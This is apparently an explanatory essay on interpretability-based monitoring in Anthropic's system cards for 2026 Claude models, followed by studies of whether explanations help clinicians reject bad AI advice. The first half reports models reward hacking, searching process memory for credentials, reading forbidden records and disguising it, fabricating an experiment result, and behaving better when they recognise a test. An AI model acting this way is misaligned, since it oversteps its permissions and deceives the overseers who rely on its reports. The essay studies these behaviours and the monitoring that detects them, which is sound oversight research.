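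### Monitoring a model during training

For Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from 2026, Anthropic used features to search many training transcripts. The researchers first listed concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), and used contrasting examples to find a matching feature for each. They then sampled transcripts from the model's later training and flagged those on which a feature's highest activity exceeded the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the concept. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

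The sorting is necessary because such a threshold flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature. With 20 unrelated features, about 18% of ordinary transcripts ($1-0.99^{20}$) would trigger at least one flag.

In one flagged episode, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the file system for grading criteria. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature called "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it planned this. The solution was valid, so a check of the output alone could easily have passed it. Anthropic worried that rewarding the episode would teach the model to ignore restrictions.

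This monitoring has the clearest documented effect on oversight. Anthropic reports that it sometimes corrected training problems the pipeline had found, but does not say how many or which. Anthropic never used feature activity as a training signal, which seems wise because a model trained to suppress a "deception" feature might learn to deceive without activating it.

The researchers also examined cases in which earlier versions of Mythos Preview had been too aggressive. One version was asked to push a signed code change but lacked the necessary credentials, so it searched the memory of a running process for them. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search, but steering strongly towards it suppressed the search, often because the model stopped and refused. Anthropic found several features for forbidden actions that promoted the action in some contexts and prevented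 it in others. Removing such a feature to make the model safer could therefore make it more likely to take the forbidden action.

In another case, the model's instructions forbade it to read database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and submitted it without disclosing where it came from. It also widened the margin of error, reasoning in writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anyone reading the transcript could detect the cover-up, so the features mainly helped to assess intent. None of the worrying features was active when the model wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the search was too broad by accident. This interpretation is plausible, but inactive features are weak evidence for it.

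### Descriptions in words take over

Anthropic used an activation verbalizer instead of features to estimate how often Mythos Preview recognised a test without mentioning it. The verbalizer resembles the activation oracles in AuditBench, but it describes activations in words instead of answering questions about them. The researchers applied it at the start of each reply in their automated audits, after removing conversations that openly mentioned testing. They found no sign of test recognition in 83.0% of replies, unclear signs in 9.4% and recognition in 7.6%, most of it unspoken. They also found recognition in seven of about 2,700 replies from real coding sessions inside the company.

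The low rate in real sessions shows that the verbalizer doesn't report tests indiscriminately. This control is weaker for dramatic conversations, and Anthropic notes that false alarms could be more common in real situations with higher stakes. The verbalizer can also invent details. A probe built from contrasting prompts agreed with it only weakly, so at least one of the two measures must be unreliable.

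The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, cites a figure of about 29% for transcripts in which the model recognized a test without saying so. This matches the share of conversations with at least one sign of such recognition. The share is more than half for whole investigations, which can contain many conversations. The institute argues that developers should rely less on pre-release tests and more on staged deployment and monitoring in use.

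The suppression experiment also no longer used features. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic steered against three contrastive vectors, for being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The controls were vectors from unrelated pairs of sentences, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppression moderately increased bad behaviour, mostly cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model. Even with suppression, the early version used in this experiment behaved better than the unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had used the same general method for Opus 4.6, whose system card it published in February (Anthropic, 2026).

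By September, written descriptions had replaced features in the main analysis of internals too. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes a Claude-based investigator with a natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a written explanation. The investigator looked for places where these explanations differed from what the model had written or went beyond its visible behaviour, and people reviewed the patterns it found. In some transcripts, the model left out a caveat it apparently considered important. In others, it acted as if a user had approved an action when the user had not.

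In one example, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version "wins decisively" in its runs. The explanations described this as a fabricated experiment. A reader could have reached the same conclusion from the transcript, because the model had no tool for running code, but the explanations add evidence that the model represented the claim as made up rather than confusing a plan with a result.

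The investigator read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so the analysis was better suited to explaining suspicious episodes than to finding new ones. Anthropic also reports no steering in this part of the card, so it is unclear whether the states described affected what the model did. Researchers can suppress a feature using the direction that comes with it, but they would first have to turn a sentence into a direction.

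### Effects on training, risk ratings and releases

The cards give reasons for several decisions, and internals appear in few of them.

| Decision | Documented reason |
|---|---|
| Release Sonnet 4.5 with AI Safety Level 3 protections | Capability tests could not rule out the risks that these protections address |
| Correct some problems in Mythos Preview's training | Feature monitoring had found them |
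| Withhold Mythos Preview from general release | Its ability to find and exploit software flaws |
| Raise the alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" by the release of Mythos 5.1 | Incidents during cybersecurity evaluations |

Anthropic explains its choice of protections for Sonnet 4.5 entirely by tests of dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons. The work on internals supported a separate judgement, that the model was probably more trustworthy than earlier ones. Behavioural tests had already provided evidence for that judgement, and the suppression experiments made Anthropic more cautious about it without reversing it. The experiments also led Anthropic to call for more realistic tests.

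Anthropic mainly compared new models with earlier Claude models. This can show that a model has improved, but not whether taking a bad action in 8% of honeypots is acceptable. If a developer announced before the experiment which result would delay a release, outsiders could see whether the evidence influenced the release decision.

In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz attributes the withholding of Mythos Preview to the danger of giving attackers unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. He does not cite a hidden motive found in the model's activations as a reason.

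The higher risk rating followed four incidents, described by Anthropic, in which Claude believed it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. To look for more cases, the company searched transcripts for web addresses and similar signs, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found no others as serious. The change in rating was therefore based on the models' behavior, and the search for further evidence used text, not activations.

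Analysis of a model's internals can still influence a rating indirectly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases the rating on a series of claims, one of which is that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely given the alignment assessment. In the system cards, that assessment includes the analysis of internals. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. Showing how much the internal evidence counts would require an account of how the rating would change without it.

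### Disagreement over the latest cards

Critics have mostly asked for more evidence about test recognition. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates test recognition. Many of the models that evaluate Claude are Claude models themselves, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This criticism also applies to the September investigator, because a Claude model reads explanations of another Claude model's activations. Anthropic left the risk rating for Opus 4.8 at "very low" despite more frequent remarks about tests, according to the review *Claude Opus 4.8*.

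In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic introduced more detailed measurements of whether the model recognised that it was being tested, and reported that the model did not always say so when it did. In the system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest.

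The latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, share the same network and came out on 9 November 2026. For this release, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed audit transcripts, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10 for the model's recognition that it was being tested. A score of 6 or more means that internal evidence links this recognition to a concrete choice. The blogger cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached this level, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, and that the system card contains almost nothing about how behaviour would differ without this recognition.

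The objection is sound, because a link between recognizing a test and making a choice could mean either that the model refused a harmful request because it recognized the test, or that it complied because it treated the situation as unreal. The two cases require opposite corrections to the audit's results, and a single percentage does not distinguish them. The earlier suppression experiments indicated at least roughly which case applied.

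A simple outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Fable 5.2 in a coding environment where it could cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The test used one environment and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

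In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) nevertheless tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk of misalignment remains low. The added line shows how the model behaves when it is told about a test, but a release assessment must also account for tests that the model recognises unprompted. Anthropic could remove the added line and suppress test recognition in the same environment. If cheating rose well above 34%, while steering along random directions with equal strength left it unchanged, the original figure would understate how often the model cheats when it believes the task is real.

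## Clinicians' decisions with and without explanations

A hospital that used a treatment policy would rely on its doctors to catch bad doses. Developers add explanations partly in the hope that doctors will notice when the policy's reason for a recommendation is wrong. Researchers have tested whether explanations help in this way with intensive care doctors, hospital clinicians and primary care physicians, using recorded or simulated cases.

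### Trust, agreement, accuracy and rejection

Studies of explanations measure four outcomes and often treat one as evidence of another. Trust is how much people say they trust a system, agreement is how closely they follow its advice, and accuracy is how often their final decision is right. The fourth outcome is how often they reject wrong advice.

An explanation could raise clinicians' trust in a policy and their agreement with it while making their decisions worse. For example, suppose the imaginary dosing policy chooses between keeping and raising the dose for 100 patients and is right about 70 of them.

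| Outcome | Recommendation alone | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Right recommendations followed | 60 of 70 | 66 of 70 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 10 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Agreement | 70% | 88% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 67% | 27% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 74% |

The explanation adds six correct decisions where the policy was right and loses twelve where it was wrong. More generally, let $q$ be the share of recommendations that are right, $h$ the share of right ones that doctors follow, and $m$ the share of wrong ones that they follow. With two options,

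$$\text{agreement}=qh+(1-q)m,\qquad \text{accuracy}=qh+(1-q)(1-m).$$

If an explanation raises $h$ and $m$ by the same amount $\delta$, accuracy changes by $(2q-1)\,\delta$. An explanation that persuades doctors without helping them judge the advice will therefore improve accuracy whenever the policy is right more than half the time. To find out whether doctors have learned to judge the policy, researchers have to include enough wrong recommendations and report those results separately.

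### Prescribing for sepsis with four kinds of information

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) measured how much advice changed doctors' prescriptions. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour for 16 patients with sepsis. After four practice patients, the doctors saw each of the other 12 patients' data in one of four ways: alone, with the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, with a dose recommended by an AI system, or with the AI dose and an explanation.

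The recommendations came from the AI Clinician, a policy trained on the records of 17,083 patients. Every doctor worked under all four conditions, with different patients in each, so the researchers could compare prescriptions for the same patient across conditions. The table shows how much the doses differed from those prescribed by doctors who saw only the patient's data.

| Added information | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | p-value | Shift in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) | p-value |
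|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Adding the explanation changed the average shift by only 5 ml per hour, but this estimate is imprecise. If the published standard deviations describe variation across the 24 patients in the experiment, the margin of error is about 40 ml per hour, so the explanation could have had a moderate effect in either direction. The researchers' conclusion that AI advice was more influential than other doctors' doses is also uncertain. The gap was only 20 ml per hour, and the p-values compare each condition with no advice rather than comparing the conditions with each other.

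The measure also doesn't account for direction, so a doctor who moved away from the recommended dose counts the same as one who moved towards it. And because nobody knows the best dose for these patients, we can't tell from a shift whether the advice made treatment better or worse.

On average, doctors in training rated the usefulness of the explanations at 2.22 out of 5, and senior doctors rated it at 1.97. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor followed the explained recommendations. Nagendran and colleagues therefore doubt that questionnaires can measure an explanation's influence. Their comparison only partly supports this, because a doctor may follow an explained recommendation because of the dose itself. Separating the explanation's influence from the dose's would require comparing each doctor's behaviour with and without explanations, but each doctor saw only about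 three patients in each condition.

### An explanation that did not depend on the dose

The interpretation of this result depends heavily on the kind of explanation used. The AI Clinician sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends one combination of doses for each group. The explanation listed the five variables on which the patient was closest to the group's average. Nagendran and colleagues call this simple feature importance, but it doesn't use Shapley values or gradients.

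Such a list shows how a patient is typical of the group, but not why the policy chose that group's dose. The list would have been identical if the policy had recommended ten times as much vasopressor for the same group.

The list may not even show why the patient belongs in the group. Suppose two groups both have an average temperature of 37°C, but their average blood pressures are 55 and 75. A patient with a temperature of 37°C and a pressure of 62 belongs in the first group. Temperature would top the list because it matches the average exactly, although only blood pressure separates the groups. Several doctors said the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible, and this way of choosing them could be one reason. The experiment is therefore evidence against this kind of list, but it provides little evidence about explanations that identify what changed the dose.

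### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

The same research group then tested whether doctors would reject dangerous advice (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). They placed 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a patient mannequin, a nurse played by a researcher, and a large screen for AI recommendations. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and the two unsafe ones called for extreme over- or underdosing.

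The doctors chose doses before seeing the advice and again afterwards. They also said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure for unsafe advice, 92%, because it also counts doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Asking would probably have protected the patient, but it doesn't show that the doctor had noticed the danger. Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any advice, and in 57% after seeing unsafe advice. If doctors who let the unsafe advice through asked at the same 57% rate, their requests would add about 10 percentage points to the 83%, close to the increase Festor and colleagues report.

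Each recommendation came with four explanations on the screen:

- how much better the system rated its dose than the alternatives;
- the change in mortality it predicted;
- the five most important input variables;
- the three training examples with the most influence.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyses data from the half of the doctors whose eye-tracking recordings were usable. These doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one place) compared with 704 when it was safe. Average fixations on the explanations rose from 75 to 94, which was not a clear difference.

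Nagendran and colleagues may slightly overstate their finding when they attribute almost all of the extra attention to the recommendation itself. If 75 and 94 are averages per explanation, the four explanations together received 76 of the 258 extra fixations. They also acknowledge that 19 doctors were too few to detect a difference reliably.

The doctors had little reason to study the explanations. For any given patient, the explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so doctors could use them to spot a problem only when they didn't match the dose. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe advice, but because they all saw explanations with every recommendation, the experiment can't show whether they would have stopped more or less without them.

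Doctors are not always this good at rejecting bad advice. In an experiment by Micocci and colleagues, cited by Nagendran and colleagues, only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. Intensive care doctors probably find an extreme drug dose easier to recognise. Nagendran and colleagues also cite Shafti and colleagues, who found that people without clinical training followed AI advice more when it came with an explanation, but that good and poor explanations had about the same effect.

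### Explanations that revealed a bias

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations that contained a warning. Clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A random half of the clinicians saw explanations with the AI predictions, in the form of highlighted areas on the X-ray. The models diagnosed patients but did not recommend treatments.

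In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour and colleagues showed each clinician nine cases: two without an AI prediction, six with one, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Some of the AI models were systematically biased. Clinicians were 73% accurate on cases without AI. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw predictions and explanations from a standard model, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions alone from a biased one. The researchers found that explanations did not reduce this harm.

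According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations clearly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who looked closely at the highlighting could have realised that the model was using signs of age to diagnose patients.

This is stronger evidence against explanations than the sepsis experiments provided, because the useful information was on the screen. It may not have helped because highlighting shows which part of an image affected the model's output, but not which feature of that part mattered. A clinician who sees a highlighted shoulder has to work out that the model is responding to thin bones, and that thin bones indicate age. A label such as "patient's age: +30 points towards pneumonia" would make the bias much easier to see. Repeating the experiment with such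 labels would show whether clinicians had failed to understand the bias or had understood it and followed the advice anyway.

### Shapley values compared with plain advice

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) studied 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made each decision before and after seeing the system's recommendation, which was shown alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and a clinical explanation in words.

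The study measured agreement as weight of advice, which is usually

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final decision}-\text{initial decision}}{\text{advice}-\text{initial decision}}.$$

A doctor who first orders two units of blood, sees a recommendation of six and then orders five has a weight of advice of 0.75. Among senior doctors, the average was 0.34 with the result alone, 0.57 with SHAP values and 0.73 with the clinical explanation added. Among residents, the averages were 0.51, 0.59 and 0.73. In the surgical departments, the differences could be due to chance (0.48, 0.50 and 0.58).

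Doctors tended to follow the advice more closely when the system explained it, particularly in words. Trust, satisfaction and usability ratings correlated with acceptance. But the study did not measure whether the final orders were better, so its results don't show whether the explanations made doctors too willing to accept mistakes.

Other studies of SHAP values have examined clinicians' understanding or preferences, not their decisions. *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) assessed how well 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians understood the values. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians compared SHAP with two other kinds of explanation for a model that predicts whether COVID-19 patients need hospital care.

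*Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes a survey in which 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports increased their trust in a model that detects abnormal heart rhythms, and nine said they would be comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid. They rated example reports and did not have to decide when the model was wrong. A report that made a wrong diagnosis convincing could also score well on such a survey.

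Shapley values might help doctors reject bad advice, but these studies give no evidence that they do. In their study of how sonographers respond to model predictions and explanations, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) also conclude from earlier work that the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions is still poorly understood.

### Persuasive explanations from language models

In an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Orson Xu and colleagues measured how accurately 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions with help from an AI model designed to work equally well across skin tones. The help improved accuracy and reduced the differences in accuracy between skin tones. The researchers also varied the explanations, some of which came from language models that can process images.

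HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that the language models' explanations made people more confident even when the diagnosis was wrong. People often found vague or generic reasons more convincing. The physicians resisted wrong advice better than the lay participants did, and performed best when they saw the prediction without any explanation. In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu warns that those who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be misled.

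This matters for any audit that uses a language model to turn features into readable notes. MIND's notes on robot failures often gave the wrong diagnosis, and fluent wording could make such errors harder to notice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) point out that studies of medical language models have mostly checked whether the diagnoses were correct and have neglected how the explanations affect physicians' decisions.

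People also relied more on the AI when they saw an explanation before forming their own opinion, so a hospital could ask doctors to enter a provisional decision first. The doctors in Festor and colleagues' experiment did this before every recommendation. This may have helped them reject unsafe advice, but no doctors in the experiment saw the recommendation first for comparison.

### Good decisions from poor advice

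Doctors can also improve on bad advice by following only part of it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study in which 24 intensive care clinicians used interpretable recommendations for sepsis, calls this negotiation. For example, a doctor might accept a recommendation for more vasopressor but choose a smaller increase.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) measured how well doctors use imperfect advice. The researchers first compared an AI system's recommendations with the treatment that 6,928 patients had received. The recommendations were better overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians six complex decisions, with one of three types of advice that differed in how much room they left for the physicians' own reasoning.

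Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, although the advice was best in only 31.8%. They must therefore have replaced bad advice with the best treatment in at least 24.5% of decisions, or more than a third of the cases where the advice was bad. The rate at which they agreed with the advice would not, by itself, show how often they corrected it.

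Physicians who received less prescriptive advice did worse, at 42.9%. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a definite recommendation, even a weak one, prompted physicians to reconsider their assessment. If so, a display that replaced the recommended dose with a list of reasons could make decisions worse.

The result is compatible with the harm Jabbour and colleagues found. The 31.8% figure describes the quality of the advice, not what the doctors would have chosen on their own. If they would have been right 65% of the time without advice, the recommendations would have lowered their accuracy, even though the doctors corrected many of the errors in the advice.

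### Following a stand-in for a game-playing policy

*ReShap* explains a policy by training a simpler model to copy its actions. In the human study, this model was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. Fifty participants saw four situations from the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* and had to work out which action the tree would choose. They then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

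The paper reports the participants' answers, response times and ratings only in charts. It concludes that the method preserves human comprehension and trust, but it describes no group that received a different explanation or none. The plan was for participants to compare clips of the original policy and its stand-in, but in the reported experiment they rated only the tree.

An answer counted as correct if it matched the tree's output, so the task mainly tested whether people could follow a flowchart. The tree's questions are about 16 unnamed outputs of a neural network, such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. Participants could therefore answer perfectly without learning anything about ghosts or pellets. Neither the tree's construction nor the participants' task used the Shapley values that the method computes.

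The printed tree also does not match the questions. It begins with feature 13, but the four questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12. Most of those values are in the thousands, whereas the values in the paper's worked examples for this game are below 13. The participants probably used a different tree.

Even people who understand a stand-in perfectly may misunderstand the policy. In a lunar landing game, one decision tree chose the same action as the original policy in 78% of states but earned only 46% of its return. An overseer who relied on the tree would have been wrong about the policy's action in 22% of states, and the tree's low return suggests that some of those states were important. A logistic regression matched the policy less often (73%) but earned 198% of its return. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the decision trees almost exactly matched the returns of the two policies that used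 more than one action.

### What a trial of named features would need

The people making the decisions in these experiments did not see sparse autoencoder features. The studies in which clinicians rated feature names or researchers explored dictionaries did not ask anyone to accept or reject a recommendation.

Nagendran and colleagues' eye-tracking paper suggests a suitable design, in which doctors see safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none. For the dosing policy, a good explanation could be "pressure falling: 4", if resetting this feature lowers the recommended dose. A poor one could show another patient's features. If both explanations made doctors follow the advice more, but neither helped them reject unsafe doses, the doctors would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

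To detect an increase from 83% to 93% in the share of unsafe recommendations that doctors reject, the trial would need about 160 unsafe recommendations for each version of the display, assuming the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect. It would need more if the same doctor made several of the decisions. Festor and colleagues had 76 unsafe recommendations in total.

The unsafe doses should also have different causes. Named features might reveal that the policy relies on the number of blood pressure measurements rather than their values. They would not reveal that the policy never received a laboratory result, and a reassuring list of features could make doctors less likely to check for the missing result. Researchers should therefore report rejection rates separately for faults that the features can and cannot reveal.
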